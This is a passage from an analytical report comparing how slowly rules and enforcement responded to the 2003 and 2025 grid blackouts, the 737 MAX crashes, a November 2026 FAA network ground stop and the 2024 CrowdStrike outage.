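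At 4:05:57 p.m. an overloaded line between eastern Ohio and the Cleveland area shut down after a relay mistook the overload for a short circuit. Over the next seven minutes, outages spread through Michigan, Ontario and New York, and more than 500 generating units shut down. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that 50 million people lost power. Some Americans waited four days for power to return, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from 4 to 10 billion dollars, at most a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophic loss. Newspapers counted about a dozen deaths, but in 2012 Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared death records and estimated that about 90 more people than usual had died in New York City alone.

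Investigators of the 2003 blackout ruled out the day's heat, power flows and unavailable generators as direct causes, because at 3:05 p.m., just before the first tree contact, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. They blamed FirstEnergy for failing to study its own system, leaving its operators without working tools and neglecting the trees near its power lines. They also blamed the regional bodies for giving too little help.

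Before the 2003 blackout, nobody knew about the race condition, which fell in the blind period. But past experience had shown that voltage in the Cleveland area was fragile, and neither FirstEnergy nor its regional reliability council had properly analysed this weakness.

### From voluntary rules to law

The electricity industry set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968, after the north-east blackout of 1965. NERC's members drafted its standards and voted on them. NERC found that FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators had committed seven violations related to the blackout of 14 August 2003, but it had no power to punish them. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the members knew that some standards were too vague but were slow to fix them, and companies that failed an audit did not have to correct the problems.

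In 1998 a federal advisory panel had recommended binding standards, and the industry largely agreed. The proposal went into large energy bills that repeatedly stalled in Congress over unrelated matters, such as who should pay for water pollution from a petrol additive. Congress passed it in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, two years after the blackout. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission then certified NERC to write and enforce the standards, and approved 83 of them in March 2007. They became enforceable that June, with penalties of up to a million dollars a day for each violation. The rule lag was almost nine years from the 1998 recommendation. Enforcement followed fairly quickly, and in 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay 25 million dollars over a blackout in February 2008.

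The investigators concluded that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted the start" of the 2003 blackout. That seems about right, because inspectors can see overgrown trees and the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to cut them. But NERC had no detailed standard on trees, and making a vague rule mandatory would have achieved little. No regulator would have found the race condition, though a rule requiring operators to test their alarms and keep a backup could have exposed the stall in time. The investigators also calculated that FirstEnergy would probably have prevented the cascade if it had cut off about 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m.

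Later experience is another reason not to expect too much of binding rules. In September 2011, four years after the rules took effect, the loss of one transmission line in Arizona blacked out about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico within eleven minutes. Investigators again found that planning was poor and that operators could not see what was happening in neighbouring networks.

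The 2003 cascade stopped spreading because the swings in power weakened with distance and the very high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed much of what reached them. Relays that engineers had designed to protect equipment also cut the failing region off from its neighbours, a separation that owed more to earlier precautions than to luck. Some areas inside the region, including much of western New York, kept enough generation to stay lit.

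### Thirty-three seconds in Spain

The 2025 blackout began with excess voltage. Long lines that carry little current produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Around noon on 28 April, demand was low, solar output was high, and power was swinging back and forth between Iberia and the rest of Europe. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) describes one oscillation at 12:03 that moved the voltage at two substations by more than 30 kilovolts and lasted nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, calmed these oscillations by connecting more lines and cutting exports to France. These measures also raised the voltage because they left lines more lightly loaded.

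The association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The main steps in the sequence are these, mostly as given in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants in Granada, producing 355 megawatts, disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz, producing 727 megawatts, disconnect |
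| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces, producing 928 megawatts, disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The peninsula has no voltage |

Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power. When they disconnected to protect themselves, they stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. As generation was lost and frequency fell, automatic defences cut off customers. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it could not correct the excessive voltage, because shedding demand unloads the lines and tends to raise voltage again. As when the share dealers withdrew on 6 May 2010, each disconnection was a reasonable precaution that made things worse for the others.

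Spanish rules left little margin between the normal voltage limit and the levels at which generators could disconnect. The normal upper limit on the main 400-kilovolt network was 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, and Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, might have lowered the voltage, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

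The official scale for grid incidents was also too slow to count Spain's overvoltage as a violation. Spanish voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30, according to an extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (2026).

Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to Digital Substation, together roughly half the loss in 2003. Press reports attributed about eight deaths to the blackout, including those of three members of a Galician family who breathed fumes from a home generator. Spain's main employers' federation put the economic cost at around 1.6 billion euros. Engineers restored power to the grid using supply from France and Morocco and hydropower stations that can start without outside electricity. pv Europe reports that power was fully restored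 at 12:22 a.m. in Portugal and 4 a.m. in Spain, though the Spanish government says 99.95% of the country's demand was restored only by 7 a.m.

Disconnecting the lines to France stopped the collapse from spreading to the rest of Europe, apart from a brief disturbance near the border. Nothing stopped it inside the peninsula, where the grid lost all voltage. Quick restoration limited the damage. Hospitals, water pumps and telephone masts can run for hours on batteries and diesel, so a blackout of several weeks would do far more damage per day than one that ends overnight.

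### The voltage rule of 2000

Spain's main rule on voltage, Operating Procedure 7.4, dated from March 2000 (EPRI, 2025). It required conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, keeping their reactive power in a constant ratio to their output whatever the voltage. Such a plant can't respond when voltage rises, and if it cuts its output quickly, perhaps because the market price has fallen, it absorbs less reactive power and pushes voltage up. This mattered little when renewables were a small part of the supply, but by 2025 they often provided most of it at midday.

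Solar industry associations said in a statement published by Strategic Energy that the law did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control at the time. However, the blog post *2025-April-28*, from the Polytechnic University of Valencia, quotes a 2014 decree under which plants of 5 megawatts or more could volunteer for the service, and an operating procedure that would include them "when the regulation allows it". The government had therefore permitted them to take part in principle, but there was no working arrangement for it until a rule put the decree into practice eleven years later.

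There were also more recent warnings. By September 2023 Red Eléctrica had run a trial of a new voltage service, and it acknowledged in its report on the trial that voltages sometimes exceeded the legal range. On 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout, several plants disconnected because of high voltage, and some of them did so again in the first seconds of the collapse. The energy regulator, the CNMC, approved a new version of the procedure on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. Counting from the 2023 report, the rule lag was 21 months. The quick approval after the blackout suggests that little of that time was spent solving technical problems.

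Enforcement took longer because plants had to prove that they could provide the service before taking part. Parliament also slowed the wider response in July 2025 by rejecting a government decree that included closer supervision of voltage control. The government brought back some of the measures in November through a decree that did not need a vote.

An earlier change would probably have helped, but there is reason for doubt. Conventional plants already had a duty to control voltage, and ENTSO-E found that some had not met it. The rule required them to match their reactive power target at least 75% of the time, but it set no standard for response speed and attached no economic consequence to failure. A plant could therefore comply and still miss its target throughout the 33-second collapse. Extending that duty to solar plants would have achieved little unless the regulator had also required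 a fast, automatic response and checked for it, which was possible with existing technology.

### Who was to blame

Cándido (2025) reported in *A Power Outage, Two Reports, and Some Shadows* that the government's committee blamed both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the power stations. Red Eléctrica had ordered ten conventional units to run for voltage control on 28 April. One in the south-west broke down the evening before, and the operator did not schedule a replacement for the middle of the day. The committee also concluded that power stations with a duty to control voltage had not absorbed enough reactive power, and that some plants had disconnected when they should have stayed on.

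Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed the generators. It said that it had planned the day correctly, assuming every plant would obey the rules, but that some plants had disconnected improperly and others had broken the voltage procedure. Together, it said, these failures went far beyond what the N-1 rule requires a grid to survive. In October Red Eléctrica (2025) added that more than 40 conventional units with voltage duties were running at noon. This is consistent with the committee's figure of ten, which counts only the units that the operator had specifically ordered on for voltage control. The association of large electricity companies, whose members include Iberdrola and Endesa, replied that its members' plants had followed the rules and that Red Eléctrica had left too little voltage control on the grid.

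Red Eléctrica has the weaker argument on the 75% rule. A planner who knows that plants can miss their targets without penalty should not count on all of them to perform, especially after a week of voltage trouble. But Red Eléctrica could not have inspected every protection setting in the country, and ENTSO-E's panel found that many did not match the requirements or what the system needed. The panel left the question of liability to national authorities.

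Politicians and commentators argued more about solar power than about any of this. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) describe how the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. One criticism was that solar panels lack inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes the final report's finding that much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the European grid. Renewable plants did contribute to the collapse, because of how the rules let them operate.

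### Data centres that leave the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds. About 60 data centres then switched to their own batteries and generators, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Many had protection settings that, after three dips within a minute, keep a site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

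Frequency and voltage rose, but no cascade followed. Operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that supplies reactive power. According to NERC's review, published in January 2025, planners had long studied the sudden loss of large power stations but not the sudden loss of this much demand. The hazard resembles the Spanish one because each site protects itself and the resulting rise in voltage affects everyone else. It grows with every new data centre that uses the same settings.

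The problem was recognised within six months, but rules have taken longer. NERC set up a task force on large loads in 2024 and sent the industry a formal alert in September 2025. Companies had to respond to the alert's recommendations but did not have to follow them. During 2026 NERC was still working on binding standards, and no continent-wide rule yet required data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips. A Texas law of June 2025 requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. This helps when power is short, but it doesn't stop them from disconnecting on their own. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked federal regulators to write rules for connecting large users, mainly to speed up connections and settle who has authority over them.

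Congress may not need to act this time, because the 2005 act covers all users of the high-voltage grid as well as its owners and operators, and regulators can argue that it already reaches data centres. But NERC's standards bind only companies in the categories it registers, and it had no category for large customers when the Virginia sites disconnected. Utilities often don't know the protection settings inside the buildings they supply.

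## Aviation: the 737 MAX crashes and the American ground stop of November 2026

Aviation authorities, unlike grid operators, can keep aircraft on the ground until somebody finds the fault. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, let the Boeing 737 MAX go on flying after one crashed in October 2018. A second crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. By contrast, when controllers' radar and radio links became unreliable on 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures nationwide within half an hour, and every aircraft in the air landed safely.

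### Software that depended on one sensor

The MAX, which entered service in 2017, is an updated version of a 1960s airliner with larger, more efficient engines. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher than on earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they pushed the nose up. To make the MAX handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A small vane on the side of the nose measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. If the measured angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down, without any action by the pilots.

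In Boeing's first design, MCAS activated only when it detected both a steep angle and a strong acceleration, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds, dropped the acceleration requirement and allowed it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The MAX had two vanes measuring the angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so after the change a single faulty vane could set it off. If the pilots corrected the tail with their switches, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

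Boeing considered such a failure survivable because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. According to the House transportation committee's report of September 2020, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2016 it asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know how powerful the software had become. Boeing had money at stake, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the next year.

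### How the FAA delegated certification

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf since the 1950s, because it has never had enough specialists to do all the work itself. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company chooses and manages the employees who approve its work for the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees.

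There is a good case for delegation, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could, and accident rates fell for decades while the FAA relied on people like them. But delegation depends on employees being free to disagree with their employer, and in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported undue pressure. Delegation also left the FAA poorly informed. The inspector general found that the FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the software had contributed to a crash.

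The inspector general had criticised the FAA's weak supervision in 2011 and again in 2015. Nevertheless, on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash, Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more.

### Between the crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a badly calibrated replacement vane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the crew, who had never heard of the software, lost control. All 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault and recovered by cutting power to the tail motor, but they did not write this in the maintenance log.

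On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of that procedure. The order did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines three days later. In December the FAA estimated that without a software change the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing some 2,900 people. The agency judged that the reminder kept the risk acceptable while Boeing rewrote the code.

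Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots cut the power to the tail motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to how the crew had flown the aircraft. The complaint is reasonable, but it also counts against the FAA, because its interim measure relied on crews responding correctly within seconds.

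China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and European authorities followed on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, 126 days after its reminder to pilots. Regulators rarely ground a model after one crash, and Lion Air's maintenance had been poor, so the FAA's decision not to ground the MAX in early November is defensible. That decision became much harder to defend in December, when the agency had its own estimate of how many more crashes to expect. Grounding the MAX then would have prevented the second crash.

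An earlier rule could have prevented both crashes. Boeing's eventual fix compares the two vanes and switches MCAS off if they disagree, limits it to one push for each steep climb, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Boeing could have done this in 2016 with the sensors already on the aircraft.

The 20-month grounding contained the harm. Boeing put its direct costs at roughly 20 billion dollars, about a fifth of the threshold for a catastrophic loss. Even the 2,900 deaths in the FAA's projection would have been less than 0.3% of a million. Airliners crash one at a time, and investigators examine each crash.

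### The reform of 2020 and its state in 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the controls without the pilot's command. It lets the FAA approve or reject the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, forbids companies to interfere with them, and bars the FAA from delegating the certification of critical new features before it has studied them. It also ordered the FAA to require safety management systems, formal procedures for finding and tracking hazards. The FAA finished that rule in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply, so this part of the reform will take full effect more than eight years after the first crash.

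The act's results so far are mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's factory workers had not put back four bolts. The act's certification rules could not have caught this production fault, but investigators also criticised the FAA's oversight of the factory. A month later an expert panel created by the act reported that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years in 2025, and that September it let the company resume issuing some of the safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, a job the FAA had taken over in 2019. Boeing therefore still certifies much of its own work, under closer supervision than in 2016.

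### The overload of 13 November 2026

The second failure happened in the FAA's own equipment. The FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure, a private network, carries radar data and radio conversations between remote sites and the controllers who need them. The defence contractor L3Harris operates it for roughly a billion dollars a year. Much of the network still uses copper telephone lines that reserve a fixed time slot for each signal. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why does the FAA still rely on copper communications lines?* (2026) explains that telephone companies are withdrawing this service, so the FAA has to move to fibre whether or not its other equipment is ready.

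On 21 October 2026 an L3Harris technician tried and failed to connect a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and work stopped. At around the same time L3Harris replaced equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The technician returned to El Dorado on 13 November. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the main fibre line had a fault the technician did not know about, which prevented the router from configuring itself. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford said the technician forced the change through and set off "a cascading event on a backup copper line".

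Messages then circulated in a loop. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable. IBTimes UK's *Why Is There a Nationwide Ground Stop Today?* (2026), a first-day report, placed the first disruption in Chicago. The disruption reached most of the en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, and several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports. Controllers' radar and radio signals cut in and out on both the main and the backup lines, according to Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026).

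L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking all traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, the two possible sources. Technicians also switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

Early reports disagreed about the scale of the failure. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* summarises the FAA's statement of 15 November, which contains the agency's own figures. CircleID's *FAA Nationwide Ground Stop Raises Concerns Over Aging Telecommunications Infrastructure* gives the times of the formal orders, and The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* gives the total for three days.

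| Measure | FAA's figure | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Technical trouble from about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time | Formal order to stop departures at 3:54 p.m. |
| End | Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. | Formal cancellation at 8:19 p.m. |
| En-route centres affected | 17 of 22 | All 22, in the transportation secretary's first account |
| Flights cancelled | About 12,462 on 13 November, 9,082 of them by major airlines | 9,132 on the tracking site FlightAware; more than 18,000 over three days |

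The formal order lasted 4 hours and 25 minutes, the longest nationwide ground stop since 11 September 2001. The FAA cautioned that its count included cancellations the stop did not cause.

### Three explanations for one router

L3Harris (2026) blamed "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers", which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse, and asked the router's manufacturer, Juniper Networks, for new software. Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, replied that the device had worked as the installer configured it (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators on 2 December that the router was sound and that L3Harris had configured it wrongly (MeriTalk, *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*).

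All three have an interest in the answer. Duffy was asking Congress for 50 billion dollars, and the companies risk losing business. Their accounts also overlap more than they admit, because a misconfigured router may do harm only when it connects to an older type that handles its messages differently. Bedford's preliminary analysis did not settle the matter. According to MeriTalk, he blamed the installation but also acknowledged a design flaw in the network. He is right about the flaw, because technicians will sometimes make mistakes, and a mistake at one radio site in Arkansas should not have been able to disrupt controllers across the country.

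Duffy said he could not get the network's logs because L3Harris owned them. L3Harris said FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. According to The Straits Times, Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. Duffy has asked the department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and the FAA's supervision of it. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) quotes a memo in which Duffy listed possible failings in testing, installation and monitoring.

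### Who had been warned

The FAA had been warned for years that its equipment was old. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that had warned about derivatives in 1994, reviewed the 138 systems that the FAA uses to control air traffic. It judged that the agency could not sustain 51 of them and might not be able to sustain 54 more. In September 2026 an equipment failure and a severed fibre cable delayed or cancelled thousands of flights in the north-east (Williams, 2026, *Outdated FAA systems blamed for flight disruptions as officials seek $30B modernization*). When the ground stop left Rossana D'Antonio, president-elect of the American Society of Civil Engineers, stranded in New York, her first thought was "We told you so" (HeadTopics, 2026, *Why the U.S. air traffic control system still relies on an 'antique'*).

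Seven months earlier, on 14 April 2026, four senators and six members of the House had also written to Bedford about two equipment failures in March at Potomac TRACON, which handles flights around Washington. In the letter, which Sen. Kaine's office (2026) published, they asked whether managers had known of the risk, whether the FAA had a plan for redundancy, and whether it would review similar facilities. The letter focused on one building and did not mention the national network, so it is weak evidence that anyone foresaw the November failure.

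Senators wrote again on 16 November to ask what the affected facilities had in common, who oversaw the conversion to fibre, and which safeguards should have stopped a local problem from spreading, according to the Eurasia Review opinion article *Digital Failures Cross Borders, Who Has the Authority To Intervene?* These questions address the danger much more directly than the April letter did, but the senators could ask them only because the network had just failed.

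The FAA had a more specific warning from its previous nationwide stop. On 11 January 2023 the system that sends pilots notices about hazards, such as closed runways, failed after contract workers accidentally deleted files. AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights* reported that technicians had found a corrupted file in both the main system and its backup. A restart took longer than expected, and the FAA halted departures for less than two hours. Tim Campbell, a former American Airlines executive, told Fortune (2023) that people had long worried about the FAA's technology, not only the notice system. That June Congress passed a law to improve the notice system, but it did nothing for the network that carries radar and radio.

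In 2023 and again in 2026, the FAA's backup failed along with its main system. Backups are usually installed in case a part stops working. They give little protection against a part that keeps running and sends bad data, because the data can reach the backup too. The vane on the Lion Air aircraft had the same kind of fault, as it kept sending a wrong angle. Even a standard like the power grid's N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any one component, would not have been enough, because the FAA's network also needed to survive a component that would not stop transmitting.

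The closest precedent was in 2009. Hanson recounts that an outage that year delayed 820 flights, and that the inspector general traced it to a router that a Harris technician had misconfigured. Harris became L3Harris in a 2019 merger. The FAA had therefore known for up to seventeen years that one badly configured router could disrupt air traffic.

### Why the ground stop limited the harm

Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. Traffic then fell with each landing because few new flights took off from American airports. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working throughout, which gave controllers enough capacity to guide the remaining aircraft and the medical, police and military flights that the FAA let through.

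The ground stop worked because aircraft on the ground are safe and because someone had the power to order it at once. Like the five-second pause in the E-mini market in 2010, it gave people time to look for the fault. It did not fix the fault, but it kept the unreliable network from putting aircraft at risk of collision, and the harm became lost time and money. If the disruption affected 1.5 million passengers, as The Straits Times reports, each would have had to lose about 67,000 dollars for the total to reach 100 billion. Airlines had already seen how costly a sudden halt could be in July 2024, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike led to thousands of cancelled flights.

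Stopping departures would have helped less if every radar and radio link had failed at once. Pilots have procedures for losing contact, and airliners carry collision-warning equipment, but those would offer little protection for 3,500 aircraft. The 24 minutes between the first trouble and the order mattered little because the failure was partial, which was partly luck.

The FAA could have used the same remedy in the autumn of 2018, when it had the legal power to ground the MAX. It knew less about the hazard then because Boeing held most of the evidence, while in 2026 the FAA's own controllers could see their screens flicker. A mistaken grounding would also have lasted longer than a mistaken ground stop. A ground stop ends as soon as the network is stable, whereas a grounded model cannot fly until the regulator certifies a repair. Officials therefore find it easier to order a pause of a few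 hours than one with no end date.

### Operator and regulator in one agency

The FAA's two roles helped it on 13 November because the agency that saw the failing links could also stop the flights, without first persuading a separate company to give up revenue.

The FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control. It can fine an airline that neglects its maintenance or ground its aircraft, but no outside regulator can do the same to the FAA. A unit inside the agency oversees its air traffic service, and the inspector general and the GAO can criticise it, but none of them can force a repair. Other countries separate the two jobs. In Britain, a company called NATS runs air traffic control and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates it. In 2017 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a plan to move American air traffic control into a non-profit corporation, but the full House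 never voted on it.

Separating air traffic control from its regulator does not guarantee reliable software. NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, has a separate regulator, but on 28 August 2023 a single unusual flight plan shut down both its main and backup systems for processing flight plans, disrupting travel for more than 700,000 passengers. A separate regulator would probably have asked harder questions about the FAA's network, but it might not have found the fault that caused the ground stop.

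In both American cases, the more serious problem was that the FAA relied on a company for information about that company's own work. It relied on Boeing to describe how MCAS behaved and on L3Harris to monitor the network that L3Harris ran. According to ABC News, Duffy told senators that the FAA's oversight of the contractor was "not to the level we should have" and that people with the right skills were hard to hire. The FAA gives the same reason for delegating certification. Duffy proposes hiring another company to monitor L3Harris, which would help only if the FAA keeps enough experts to understand the monitor's reports.

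Eurasia Review's article suggests a cheaper measure, which is to include in every such contract a short statement of who may approve a change, who checks it and against which duty, who can reverse it, and what happens if evidence is missing. The last item would have been useful in the dispute over the logs.

### Slow governance or poor change control

The network failed while the FAA was replacing it, so the age of the equipment can't be the whole explanation. Change control is the set of procedures an organisation uses to test, approve, schedule, monitor and, if necessary, reverse changes to a working system. Several of these steps seem to have gone wrong in El Dorado. After the first attempt failed, nobody found the faulty line before the second. The technician continued when the router would not configure itself. The work took place on a busy Friday afternoon because the FAA usually saved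 night work for its major facilities, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. It then took hours to isolate two remote sites.

Better procedures would probably have prevented the failure even on the old network. The technician could have tested the line first, or restored the old connection when the new one malfunctioned. A limit on how much traffic one site could send would have contained the flood. Replacing the network ten years earlier would have left less old equipment to overload, but technicians would still have had to install thousands of routers, and a careless installation could have gone wrong then too.

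L3Harris can fairly reply that it has moved thousands of sites to fibre with little interruption, and that one failure is poor evidence of general carelessness. But the rollout of these routers had barely begun. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that L3Harris had told lawmakers it had installed 400 of them and that only 69 were operating, out of more than 3,600 that the FAA plans to convert. The fault therefore appeared with under 2% of the planned routers running. If L3Harris is right that the old and new routers clash, the risk is highest while both are on the network, and that period will last for years.

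Poor change control better explains what happened on 13 November, but slow governance explains why nobody had corrected that weakness. After 2009 the FAA had reason to watch its contractor's configuration work closely, yet by Duffy's own account it was not doing so in 2026. This is an enforcement lag, though in a looser sense than at Knight Capital, because the FAA was enforcing a contract rather than a published rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Air-Traffic Outage Exposes Risks in FAA Modernization* (2026) reports that the GAO had also found the FAA running its modernisation through 11,389 separate schedules with no master plan, which makes it hard for managers to see which changes might conflict.

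The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the problem is delay, the FAA should move faster, and Duffy has argued for more money on those grounds. But if the problem is careless change, moving faster will cause more failures. William Voss, a former FAA executive, told NPR that the work should have started much earlier but that the government was now rushing it without enough planning. He is probably right on both points. The FAA plans to replace its last copper lines by December 2028 and had converted 2,560 of 5,170 by May 2026. It has paused new installations of Juniper routers while investigators work, but the telephone companies are still withdrawing the copper lines that those routers were meant to replace.

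## Shared software and cloud: the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from the American security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers in hospitals, airlines, banks and government offices around the world. The firm's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected Windows machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because so many of Falcon's buyers were large organisations that run essential services.

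### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Falcon consists of a program on each machine, called the sensor, and small files of patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike sends out new files several times a day, which lets it respond to new kinds of attack without changing the program.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave the sensor a way to detect attackers who misuse named pipes, channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to this change. The definition of the new feature listed 21 fields, but the code on each machine supplied values for only 20. In CrowdStrike's tests and in the four updates it released in March and April, the pattern for the 21st field was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. A tool that checked each file before release missed the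 mismatch because it relied on the definition with 21 fields.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update with a specific pattern in the 21st field. To match that pattern, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and reached into an invalid part of the computer's memory. Programmers usually prevent this with a bounds check, which compares the requested position with the length of the list. CrowdStrike had left out that check and added it six days after the release.

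The same mistake in a web browser would probably have crashed only the browser. But Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware for every other program. When a kernel component reads invalid memory, Windows shuts down the whole machine.

CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once. It released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Customers could not delay the pattern files, so a hospital that kept a slightly older sensor as a precaution still received the faulty file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would very probably have stopped the release.

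As an outside check, Microsoft certifies each new version of the sensor after extensive tests, which include the pattern files current at the time. It did not test the files that CrowdStrike released afterwards, so certification missed the part of the product that changed most often. CrowdStrike stresses that these files are configuration data, not code. That is accurate, but a faulty file still crashed the machines, and the distinction may help explain why the company checked these files less strictly than code.

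### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike replaced the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Macs, Linux computers and any Windows machine that was offline during that time were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). The release came after midnight on the American east coast and before the working day in western Europe, so many office computers were off, but servers run all night and were still exposed.

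Machines that had already stored the faulty file crashed every time they restarted, often before they could connect to the internet and download the corrected one. This happened because Windows loads Falcon's kernel driver early in start-up, so that it can catch malware that also starts early. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired connection, which comes up faster than wifi. If that failed, somebody had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed as well.

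Engineers could not physically access rented cloud servers, but they could detach a server's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. Microsoft also suggested restarting machines on its own cloud repeatedly, up to 15 times according to 404 Media's *To Fix CrowdStrike Blue Screen of Death Simply Reboot 15 Straight Times*.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July and reported a week later that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. That percentage includes the many that never went down, so it does not show how many of the 8.5 million machines were still out of action. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in 78 minutes, but recovery took about ten days.

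### Hospitals, airlines and banks

In the Ohio blackout, the failure passed from one power line to the next, but the computers of CrowdStrike's customers failed together because they all ran the same component, as in the earlier arithmetic example where 80 million people rely on one part. The harm then spread to people who had never heard of the company.

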